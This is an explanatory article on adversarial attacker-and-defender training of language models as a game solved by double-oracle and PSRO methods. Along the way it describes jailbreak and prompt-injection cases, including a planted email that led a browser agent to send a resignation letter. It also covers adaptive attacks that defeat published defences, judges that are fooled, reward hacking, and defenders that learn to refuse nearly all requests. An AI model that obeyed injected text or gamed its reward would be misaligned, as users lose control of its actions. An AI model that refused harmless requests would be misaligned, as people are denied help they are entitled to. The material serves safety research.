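# Population-based adversarial training of language models as restricted-game solving

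## Attack-and-defence training and the game theory it borrows

Attack-and-defence training is a method for making language models harder to misuse. A developer trains one model, the attacker, to write inputs that make a second model, the defender, fail, and trains the defender to handle them. The defender might fail by giving instructions for a crime, or by sending a private file to a stranger because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Security teams call the two roles the red team and the blue team. Since the attacker earns reward when the defender loses it, researchers model the contest as a two-player game. The training also resembles the double oracle method, an older technique from game theory that solves a huge game by solving a small one and adding to it.

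### How a chat model learns from rewards

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. After its initial training on a large body of text, it can only continue what it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a 2024 model. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied the name and then continued with other politicians and fragments of calendar data.

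Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant in three steps. First, they train it to reproduce the answers in many good question-and-answer pairs, token by token. Next, they collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, and fit a reward model that predicts those judgments by giving each answer a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this update has the same form as the one in the first step, except that the model trains on its own answers and each answer counts in proportion to its reward.

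So at this stage nobody shows the model a correct answer. It gets its own attempts and a number for each, and if the number is wrong it learns the wrong thing. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the usual precaution is a penalty for straying. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

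Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (the "policy"), and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning began. The KL term measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

In attack-and-defence training, the reward comes from the exchange between the two models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, reward the attacker for causing a valid failure and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the task requirement, the defender could earn its reward by refusing everything. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, warn of this kind of shortcut, such as a model learning to refuse whenever a password appears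 in the conversation.

### Attacks, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Common types are rewording, fictional role-play and approaching the forbidden subject indirectly. A prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that gets a model to act against its legitimate instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration against a browser agent, a model that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. An attacker model planted an email containing an instruction in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and followed the instruction, sending a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

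Here, "less trusted" means lower in Guo and colleagues' ranking of the sources of text in a conversation, which runs from the system message written by the model's provider, through the application developer and then the user, to anything a tool returns, such as a web page. The model should start with all possible responses and work down the ranks, narrowing the set with each instruction and ignoring any instruction that would leave it empty. A prompt injection succeeds when lower-ranked text displaces a higher-ranked instruction. This can happen through a tool, or in a chat when a user's message overrides the developer's.

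Someone or something must then decide whether an attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that takes a response and the original harmful request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A few lines of code will do where the question is whether a secret number leaked. Jailbreaks rarely allow that, and the judge is usually another language model. The scale that human labellers used for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives an idea of what it has to distinguish:

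| Level | Response | Counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit refusal with a reason | No |
| 2 | Engages, but redirects or avoids complying | No |
| 3 | Some relevant information, with heavy caveats or gaps | Yes |
| 4 | Mostly complies, with doubts or disclaimers | Yes |
| 5 | Complies fully | Yes |

The labellers graded willingness, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

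The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues show that it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If a request gets through once in a hundred tries, an attacker who may try 392 times and needs only one success has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They took the figure 392 from a published comparison in which one method had that many samples per request and its rival had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from 2023, they found that repeating each unaltered request 50 times was enough for a rate of 83%.

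Errors by the judge distort the rate too. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, purely because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

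Real judges can do worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it held only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, but those are the responses that matter when a paper reports that an attack worked. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same models. The problem is worse in training, where the judge supplies the reward, because an attacker gets as much reward for fooling the judge as for breaking the defender.

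### Why a fixed list of attacks fails

The obvious way to harden a model, training it to resist a list of known attacks, rewards good behaviour only on inputs from that list. A model can score perfectly by learning the list's surface patterns, and a later attacker has no reason to use attacks from the list.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared fixed attacks with attacks adapted to each defence. Against Meta SecAlign, a defence that trains a model on examples of prompt injection, the attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The study tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successes by hand to exclude any that had only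 fooled the judge. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several of the same defences, including Meta SecAlign, and found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time where fixed attacks had rarely succeeded. The two studies used different cases and attacks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones.

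Nasr and colleagues see a repeat of what happened with image classifiers, where models trained on attacks prepared in advance also failed against new ones. Meaningful robustness came only from searching for new attacks during training, and it covered only the kinds of attack included in the search.

Developers had been updating their lists for years, more slowly and by hand. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass as safe, retrained the classifier on them, and had the workers attack the new version. The results are too old to describe today's models, but the pattern is instructive. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the classifier retrained after round one scored 71.8 on round-one attacks and zero on round-two attacks. The next version scored 64.4 on round two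 and zero on round three. The zeros were guaranteed because workers could submit only messages that the current classifier had missed.

In the same results, the older classifier, patched after round one, scored 32.1 on the round-three attacks, all of which its successor had missed. Part of this is a selection effect, since round-three workers had to beat only the successor, but the successor was plainly not better at everything.

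Microsoft ran a similar "break-fix" cycle on its small Phi-3 models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the team assembled safety data, trained on it, ran benchmarks, gave candidate models to an independent red team, and turned the findings into data for the next round. After several rounds, harmful responses to the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average. The prompts came from the same red team whose findings had shaped the training, so the figure is better evidence of robustness to known attacks than to new ones.

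Automation has since sped up the cycle. By late 2025, OpenAI was using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections, then training its browser agent on them. *ReSI* (2026) collects new attacks against the current model in each automated round. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, object to training attackers and defenders in separate phases, arguing that the attackers overfit to exploits that no longer work while the defenders lag behind.

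*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, treats such a cycle as a way to make attacks harder, and rejects the idea that technical advances alone could guarantee safety. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Neither offers a test for when to stop the rounds, but game theory has one, at least in principle.

### The contest as a game

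A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. It is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Take the attack success rate as the attacker's payoff and its negative as the defender's. Suppose the attacker has two classes of attack and the defender has two finished models, with these invented success rates:

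| | Defence 1 (trained on role-play) | Defence 2 (trained on encoded requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 10% | 70% |
| Encoded request | 90% | 30% |

A pure strategy is a single row or a single column. No pure defence is safe here, because Defence 1 loses 90% of the time to encoded requests and Defence 2 loses 70% of the time to role-play.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If an attacker uses role-play against Defence 1, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. The attacker's best response is to switch to encoded requests, which succeed 90% of the time. The defender then switches to Defence 2, which lowers that rate to 30%. The attacker returns to role-play, which succeeds 70% of the time against Defence 2, and the defender returns to Defence 1. Both players are now back where they started, so the cycle repeats forever, even though each change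 of defence was the best response to the current attack.

The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Suppose it routes each conversation at random, to Defence 1 with probability 1/3 and to Defence 2 with probability 2/3. Role-play then succeeds $\tfrac13\cdot 10 + \tfrac23\cdot 70 = 50$ percent of the time, and encoded requests succeed $\tfrac13\cdot 90 + \tfrac23\cdot 30 = 50$ percent of the time. The attacker gets 50% whatever it does, compared with 70% in the worst case for the better single model. An attacker that uses its two attacks equally often also gets 50% against either defence. Neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

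The 50% is the game's minimax value: the lowest success rate the defender can guarantee, and also the highest the attacker can guarantee. With $M$ for the table, $p$ for the attacker's mixture and $q$ for the defender's,

$$\min_q \max_p\; p^{\top} M q \;=\; \max_p \min_q\; p^{\top} M q .$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the maximin and minimax values are equal in every finite zero-sum game if the players can randomize. That shared value depends on which models and attacks are in the payoff table. If training against both attacks produced a third model that limited each attack to a 20% success rate, the table would gain a column and the value would drop to 20%.

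Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of methods for large games, define it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\max_{p'}\; p'^{\top} M q \;-\; \min_{q'}\; p^{\top} M q' .$$

It is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. At the four steps of the cycle above, it is 80, 60, 40 and 60 percentage points. The largest gain, 80 points, is for role-play against Defence 1, the pairing with the lowest success rate in the table. A developer who tested Defence 1 only against role-play would report a reassuring 10%, even though this is where the attacker had most to gain by changing its approach. Meta SecAlign's 2% was similarly reassuring, although the attacker stood to gain at least 94 points.

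The equilibrium of a table this size can be found by hand in a minute, and linear programming can solve much larger ones, but the real table is too large to solve this way. Each prompt is a row, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if only one in $10^{400}$ made sense, $10^{100}$ would remain, not counting longer prompts or conversations of several turns. The columns are every model that training could produce, and filling in a single cell requires sampling responses and relying on a judge to assess them.

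Exploitability has the same problem, because computing it requires the best attack among all the rows, and a search that finds a good attack gives only a lower bound. When the search finds no improvement for either player, Bighashdel and colleagues call the result a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning that the available resources were not enough to refute it. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about testing defences, where the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break the defence fails. This raises the question of what a developer solves by training attackers and defenders in turn, and how anyone would know it had been solved.

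## How the double oracle loop solves a game too large to write down

A game can have too many strategies to list and still have an equilibrium that uses only a few of them. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) shows how to find such an equilibrium without writing down the whole payoff table. In its example, a robot crosses a building while an opponent tries to see it with hidden sensors. The table has a row for each route and a column for each placement of sensors.

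There are too many routes through a building to list. But given the probability of each sensor placement, a program can compute the expected penalty for crossing each patch of floor, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can then find the best route without trying every one. So finding a best response can be easy even when listing all the strategies is impractical. Game theorists call a procedure that finds best responses an oracle, and the double oracle method needs one for each player.

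The equilibrium in the robot game was also concentrated on a few options. On one map, the opponent could put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions, and its equilibrium mixture assigned 99% of the probability to four of those 32 options.

### The loop

With attacks as rows and defences as columns, the method runs as follows:

1. Give each player a pool containing one strategy, chosen arbitrarily.
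2. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may use only the strategies in its pool. This game is small, so linear programming can find an equilibrium: a mixture $p$ for the attacker and a mixture $q$ for the defender.
3. Find the attacker's best response to $q$ among all possible attacks, and the defender's best response to $p$ among all possible defences.
4. If both best responses are already in the pools, stop. Otherwise add whatever is new and go back to step 2.

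Step 3 also reveals how far the current mixtures are from solving the full game. Let $U$ be the success rate of the attacker's best response to $q$. A defender using $q$ would hold every attack to $U$ or less, so the value $v$ of the full game cannot be higher than $U$. Let $L$ be the success rate that remains when the defender makes its best response to $p$. An attacker using $p$ would get at least $L$ against any defence, so $v$ cannot be lower than $L$. With $M$ for the full payoff table,

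$$L=\min_{q'}\,p^{\top}Mq' \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_{p'}\,p'^{\top}Mq=U .$$

The gap $U-L$ is the exploitability of the pair $(p,q)$, so the loop measures exploitability in every round without extra computation. McMahan and colleagues found it more convenient to stop once the gap fell below a small tolerance than to wait for an exact repeat. This gives an approximate solution with a known limit on its error.

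Both players in the restricted game are missing strategies, so its value can be higher or lower than the full game's, depending on whose missing strategies matter more. It is therefore not a bound on the full game's value.

When the loop stops, it has solved the full game. The attacker's best response to $q$ is already in its pool, and because $p$ and $q$ are an equilibrium of the restricted game, nothing in that pool does better against $q$ than the restricted value. So $U$ equals the restricted value, and the same argument for the defender shows that $L$ does too. Since the two bounds are equal, the exploitability is zero and the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the full game, not only of the restricted one.

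In a finite game the loop must stop, because every round that does not end it adds at least one strategy. At worst, the pools grow to include every strategy in the game, and solving the full game directly would have been better. The proof also requires exact oracles, because an inexact oracle may fail to find a better strategy when one exists.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three classes of attack and three finished defender models, with these invented success rates:

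| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| A2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| A3 | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The pools start with A1 and D1. All values and bounds below are percentages.

| Round | Attacker's mixture | Defender's mixture | Restricted value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | D1 | 10 | 10 | 80 | A2 |
| 2 | A2 | D1 | 80 | 10 | 80 | D2 |
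| 3 | 7/13 A1, 6/13 A2 | 6/13 D1, 7/13 D2 | 42.3 | 40 | 42.3 | D3 |
| 4 | 7/13 A1, 6/13 A2 | D3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | nothing |

In round 1 the restricted game has a single cell, worth 10. D1 is already the defender's best response to A1, but the attacker can switch to A2, which succeeds against D1 80% of the time, so the loop adds A2 to the pool.

The attacker now has two attacks against one defence and always plays A2. The value of the restricted game rises to 80. The defender's best response is D2, which lets A2 through only 10% of the time.

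Round 3 is the first that needs a real mixture. If the defender uses D1 with probability $x$ and D2 otherwise, A1 and A2 are equally good when

$$10x+70(1-x)=80x+10(1-x),$$

which gives $x=6/13$ and a success rate of 42.3%. A similar calculation for the attacker gives 7/13 on A1. A3 would succeed only 30% of the time against the defender's mixture, so the attacker has nothing to add. The defender does have something. Against the attacker's mixture, D1 and D2 both give 42.3% and D3 gives 40%.

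With D3 in the pool, the defender stops using the other two models. The attacker's old mixture is still an equilibrium strategy, as is any mixture that plays A1 with probability between 1/2 and 4/7. Neither side can improve, so the bounds meet at 40 and the loop stops.

The loop never added A3 to the attacker's pool, although A3 succeeds three times as often as A1 against D1 and three times as often as A2 against D2. An even split between A1 and A2 beats A3 against all three defences, so the attacker never has a reason to use it. A3 still succeeds 20% of the time against the finished defence. The solution remains correct because the attacker can already get 40%, but the pools are a poor record of a model's weaknesses. They hold the attacks that were best against some mixture during the loop, so a developer who wants to know about every attack that works has to look for the rest separately.

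D3 is also unremarkable against each attack alone, since D1 is far better against A1 and D2 is far better against A2. D3's advantage appears only when the attacker mixes A1 and A2, so a procedure that never trains against mixtures can miss it.

Double oracle saves no work on a table of nine cells, because the oracles read every cell anyway. It saves work when an oracle can find the best strategy without examining every cell. McMahan and colleagues timed double oracle against solving the game directly by linear programming. On a small grid with 328 possible sensor placements, the direct solution took 104.2 seconds and double oracle took 8.4. The loop ran for 47 rounds, so fewer than 50 of the 328 placements can have entered the opponent's pool. On a larger grid with 92 placements, the times were 8,713 seconds and 18.3 seconds, though part of that difference came from a shortage of memory.

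Even with a fast shortest-path algorithm, the robot's oracle took up at least 90% of the running time. When the oracle is a training run for a language model, solving the restricted game takes almost no time by comparison, so developers need to limit the number of rounds.

### From exact oracles to learned policies

A strategy for a long game has to specify what to do in every possible situation, and no known algorithm finds the exact best response in a game the size of StarCraft. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adapted the loop to such games in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

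In PSRO, a strategy is a policy, in practice a neural network that maps what a player has observed to an action. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random. In every round, each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning over many games. For each game, the program draws an opponent from the other player's pool of policies, using weights called the meta-strategy, and keeps that opponent frozen. Freezing makes learning easier because a policy trained against a fixed mixture of frozen opponents faces an ordinary single-player problem, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt. If the opponents were also learning, the problem would keep changing during training.

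At the end of the round, the new policies join the pools. The program plays them against every policy in the opposing pool to fill in the missing cells of the payoff table. The meta-strategy solver then uses the enlarged table to compute weights for the next round. These weights are always an equilibrium in double oracle, but PSRO allows any rule for choosing them.

The payoffs are now estimates, and each cell of the table needs many simulated games to estimate well. When two pools of $K$ policies gain one policy each, the table gains $2K+1$ cells. In the attack-and-defence game, 1,000 attempts would estimate a success rate near 50% to within about three percentage points. D3's advantage in round 3 of the worked example was 2.3 points, so a developer with 1,000 attempts per cell could easily miss it. Tables can also become very large. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that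 the published table for AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that builds on similar methods, has 888 rows and 888 columns, or nearly 800,000 cells.

The idea of keeping old policies predates 2017. Bighashdel and colleagues trace PSRO partly to research on co-evolution, in which two populations of programs evolve against each other. Researchers had found that a population would lose a trait that was useless for a while and then need it again later. They built archives to prevent this, including one called the Nash memory, which stored the strategies that made up an equilibrium among those discovered so far.

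### Which opponents to train against

A meta-strategy is a list of weights on the opponents in a pool. Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older procedures are all PSRO with different weights. With the pool in order of age, the newest last, the main cases are:

- $(0,\dots,0,1)$, all the weight on the newest opponent, is iterated best response.
- $(1/K,\dots,1/K)$, equal weight on all $K$ past opponents, is fictitious play.
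- An equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle.

In a further case, both players keep learning, each training against the other's current policy rather than a frozen opponent. Lanctot and colleagues call this independent reinforcement learning.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong with the first rule. If the first policy always plays rock, the best response is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new policy beats the one before it, so the latest match always looks like progress, even though the fourth policy is identical to the first.

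Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain when this happens in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They call a game transitive if each policy $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the payoff between two policies is the difference in their ratings, $f(v)-f(w)$. In such a game, a policy that beats the latest opponent also beats all the weaker ones, so training against the newest opponent steadily raises the rating. In a purely cyclic game, every policy's wins are balanced by its losses, so no policy is better overall than any other. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game, meaning one in which both players choose from the same policies, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, so a developer may see both real progress and cycling in the same run.

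The attack-and-defence game isn't symmetric, so that theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but it can also cycle, as the game with two attacks and two defences did. In the worked example, training against only the latest opponent leads from D1 to A2, D2, A1 and back to D1. D3, which solves the game, never appears because it is not the best response to either A1 or A2 alone, so more rounds or better oracles would not help.

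*MAGIC* (2026) alternates in this way with language models, freezing the attacker while the defender trains, then freezing the defender while the attacker trains. Whether such a system cycles depends on how much of its game is transitive and how much each model retains from earlier rounds. A language model that continues training from its previous weights may keep some resistance to old attacks, unlike a rock-paper-scissors policy that can play only one move.

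Fictitious play breaks the cycle by having the learner remember every past opponent. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) works through rock-paper-scissors when ties go to rock first and then to paper. The player chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. The moves still cycle in the same order, in longer and longer runs, but the overall mixture approaches one third of each. The counts are 1, 3 and 5 after 9 rounds, and 280, 300 and 320 after 900. If a win is worth one point, the best reply to the mixture gains 2/9 of a point per game after 9 rounds and 1/45 after 900.

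Running 900 rounds is tolerable when each round only requires looking up a number in a table, but it is impractical when each round requires training a language model. Most of those rounds would also train the model to do something that an existing member of the pool already does.

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock first adds paper. The equilibrium of the game with only rock and paper is to always play paper, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium of the three-move game is to play each move one third of the time. No response improves on that, so the loop stops, but by then it has listed the entire game. As Lanctot and colleagues point out, the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors uses every move, so no smaller pool could have contained it.

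Equilibrium weights have their own weakness, which Bighashdel and colleagues describe as overfitting to the restricted game. An equilibrium can put zero weight on a strategy in the pool, and the next best response then trains as if that strategy did not exist. This happens in round 2 of the worked example. The attacker's pool holds A1 and A2, but the equilibrium puts all its weight on A2, so the defender trains only against A2 and adds D2, which A1 defeats 70% of the time. The loop corrects this one round later, but in a large game each correction takes another training run, and the budget may run out first. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried solvers that guarantee every policy in the pool a minimum share of the training games.

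Experiments have not produced a clear winner among these rules. Balduzzi and colleagues compared them on two highly cyclic games about dividing limited resources. Equal weights and equilibrium weights did about equally well, and both did much better than self-play judged by its final policy alone. Their own rule, rectified Nash, did best. It trains each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against opponents that it beats or ties with, so that the policy builds on its strengths instead of correcting its weaknesses.

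They also kept every policy that self-play had produced and evaluated the whole collection. In Colonel Blotto, the collection slightly outperformed both the pool trained with equal weights and the pool trained with equilibrium weights. In the other game, it still came last, but by a smaller margin. So some of the benefit of population methods comes from keeping old policies, whatever weights the training uses.

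Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model rewrite the code of the meta-strategy solver over many generations, keeping the versions that left the lowest exploitability. They then simplified the best version by hand. After 100 rounds, both the original and simplified versions ranked in the top three on each of 18 games, mostly variants of card and dice games, against established solvers that included equal weights and equilibrium weights. All the solvers had exact oracles and exact payoffs, so the choice of weights matters even under those conditions. But the games were small enough for a computer to search completely, and the ranking may not carry over to games where each best response is a noisy training run.

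Li and colleagues also let the language model choose separate rules for the mixture that new policies train against and the mixture whose exploitability the experimenter reports at the end. Their simplified solver used the same rule for both, but the distinction is useful. A developer might give old attacks extra weight in training so that the defender stays robust to them, and still want to measure the defender against the mixture that a capable attacker would choose.

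### The loop's parts in language-model training

To apply the loop to language models, a developer first has to decide what counts as a strategy. It can be a single prompt, which makes the pool a list of prompts, or an attacker model with fixed weights. Such a model is already a mixture of prompts, because it samples its text and may write a role-play attack one time and an encoded request the next. Ten such models can therefore cover far more than ten attacks, or hardly more than one if they have all learned the same pattern.

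*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system with a counterpart for nearly every part of the loop, including a payoff table and a solver for it. OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues) matches the loop less closely. It uses reinforcement learning as the oracle, a collection of defenders as the pool and judged success as the payoff. But the defenders learn alongside the attacker instead of staying frozen, and no step in the training loop solves a payoff table to choose which defender to attack next.

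The table sets the parts of the original robot game beside their usual counterparts.

| Part of the loop | Robot game of McMahan and colleagues | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A route, or a placement of sensors | An attacker or defender model with fixed weights, or a single prompt or written method of attack |
| Pool | The routes and placements found so far | Saved models, prompts or methods |
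| Oracle | A shortest-path algorithm for the robot; a check of every placement for the opponent | A reinforcement learning run against opponents from the pool, or a prompted model that proposes a new attack |
| Payoff entry | The exact expected cost of a route under a placement | An attack success rate, estimated from sampled conversations and a judge's verdicts |
| Meta-strategy | The equilibrium of the restricted game | The share of training given to each saved opponent, which may all go to the newest |
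| Stopping test | No new best response, or a gap between the bounds below a set tolerance | No sizeable improvement found by further training, or the end of the budget |

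## What the game's payoffs reward and what its equilibria promise

Double oracle finds an equilibrium of whatever payoff table a developer supplies. So far the payoff has been the attack success rate, which a model can bring to zero by refusing every request. Developers therefore need payoffs whose equilibria are worth reaching. An equilibrium's guarantee also depends on what information the defender has when it answers.

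### One prompt, one answer

Liu and colleagues define a one-turn game for their system, Self-RedTeam. The attacker samples a prompt $x$ from its policy $\pi_A$. The defender sees the prompt and samples an answer $y$ from $\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)$. A reward model then gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores zero or more depending on its quality, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it:

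$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; V(\pi_A,\pi_D),\qquad V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

If every safe answer scored zero, $-V$ would be the attack success rate. Because safe answers can score above zero, the payoff can be higher for a helpful answer than for a refusal.

Their Theorem 1 is that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof considers one change of strategy by each player:

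1. Suppose the defender switches to refusing everything. It then gets zero, whatever the attacker does. At an equilibrium no switch can improve its payoff, so the equilibrium payoff $V^*$ must already be at least zero.
2. Suppose there is a prompt $x_0$ on which the equilibrium defender's expected reward is negative. The attacker could send $x_0$ every time and push the payoff below zero, and so below $V^*$. It would gain by switching, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

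So there is no such prompt, and the defender's expected reward is at least zero on all of them.

This argument assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, that a refusal is always worth zero, and that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Nothing in it is specific to language models. In a restricted game, the guarantee covers only the prompts in the attacker's pool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training will reach one.

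### What counts as safe

The proof limits the average reward on each prompt. If the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt, the average is that answer's score, and a score of zero or more means the answer is safe. But language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the defender responds to some prompt with a useful answer that scores 0.4 in 95% of cases and an unsafe answer that scores −1 in the other 5%. The average is $0.95\times0.4-0.05=0.33$, well above zero, yet someone who sends the prompt 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

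An equilibrium can include some unsafe answers, but only on prompts that the attacker doesn't send. If the attacker did send such a prompt, the defender could raise its payoff by always giving the useful answer. If the prompt never comes up, that change doesn't affect the defender's expected payoff, so equilibrium doesn't require it. The attacker has no reason to send the prompt while the defender's average payoff on it is positive, because a request that deserves a refusal would hold the defender to zero. If safe answers to a prompt earn $h$, unsafe answers can make up a share $h/(1+h)$ of the total before the average turns negative. This share grows with the reward for helpfulness, from 20% when $h$ is 0.25 to half when $h$ is 1.

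"Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful answer satisfies the theorem if the reward model scores it at zero or above. Liu and colleagues scored some attacks with other judges to check whether their gains depended on the judge used in training. One of these attacks was PAIR, in which a model rewrites a prompt until it works. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, fell from 30.5% to 18.5% after training. So the gains also appeared under a different judge, though 18.5% is still well above the zero in the theorem.

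### The defender that always refuses

In the first step of the proof, the fallback is a defender that refuses everything. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that this defender can be part of an equilibrium. Every prompt earns zero against it, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one prompt to another. If the attacker sends only malicious requests, for which no answer scores above zero, the defender can't do better than refusing, so neither player gains by switching.

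La Malfa and colleagues call the defender at the other extreme an oracle defender (unrelated to the oracles of the double oracle method). It refuses malicious requests and gives the most helpful safe answer to everything else. The attacker again does best by sending only malicious requests, which hold the payoff to zero. The defender can't improve on that without answering one of them unsafely, so this is also an equilibrium.

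The payoff is zero in both cases because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. Many other defenders lie between the two, such as one that refuses every medical question and answers the rest perfectly. A developer who knew that training had reached an equilibrium still wouldn't know which of these defenders it had produced.

In practice, training can produce a model that complies with almost no requests, harmful or harmless, even without a game of this kind. Liu and colleagues compared their system with latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, latent adversarial training removed nearly all harmful answers, but it also cut compliance on a test of harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%.

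La Malfa and colleagues' second objection concerns Self-RedTeam's use of one set of weights for both roles. Each step of the proof changes one player and keeps the other fixed. With shared weights, an update to the attacker also changes the defender, so the equilibrium in the theorem may not describe where such training stops.

### Paying for helpful answers

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to put harmless prompts into the game and penalise the defender for refusing them. In both Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC*, half the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker can rewrite these to look suspicious. In a *MAGIC* experiment, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on plainly worded harmful prompts, with no attacker, complied with 50% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. The original model complied with 99%, and the version trained with the full method complied with 97%.

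Both systems score the defender in two parts. It gains $a$ points if its answer is not harmful and loses $a$ if it is. It also gains $b$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $b$ for doing the opposite. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, numbers chosen for illustration, the totals are:

| Prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 1 | −3 |
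| Harmless | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Always refusing is no longer an equilibrium strategy. It guarantees only 1 point, because the attacker can respond with harmless prompts, which the defender would do better to answer. A perfect defender gets 3 points on every prompt.

These payoffs also rule out equilibria in which the defender has a good average reward but sometimes answers unsafely. A perfect defender guarantees 3 and no defender can get more, so the equilibrium payoff is 3. If the defender averaged less than 3 on any prompt, the attacker would gain by switching to it, even if the equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt. Since 3 is also the maximum reward, the defender must give the right kind of answer every time. This works because the best possible reward is the same on every prompt, whereas in the original game it was zero on some prompts and positive on others.

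A harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores $b-a$, and refusing that prompt scores $a-b$. The two failures therefore score the same if the weights $a$ and $b$ are equal, but the harmful answer scores higher than the refusal if $b$ is larger.

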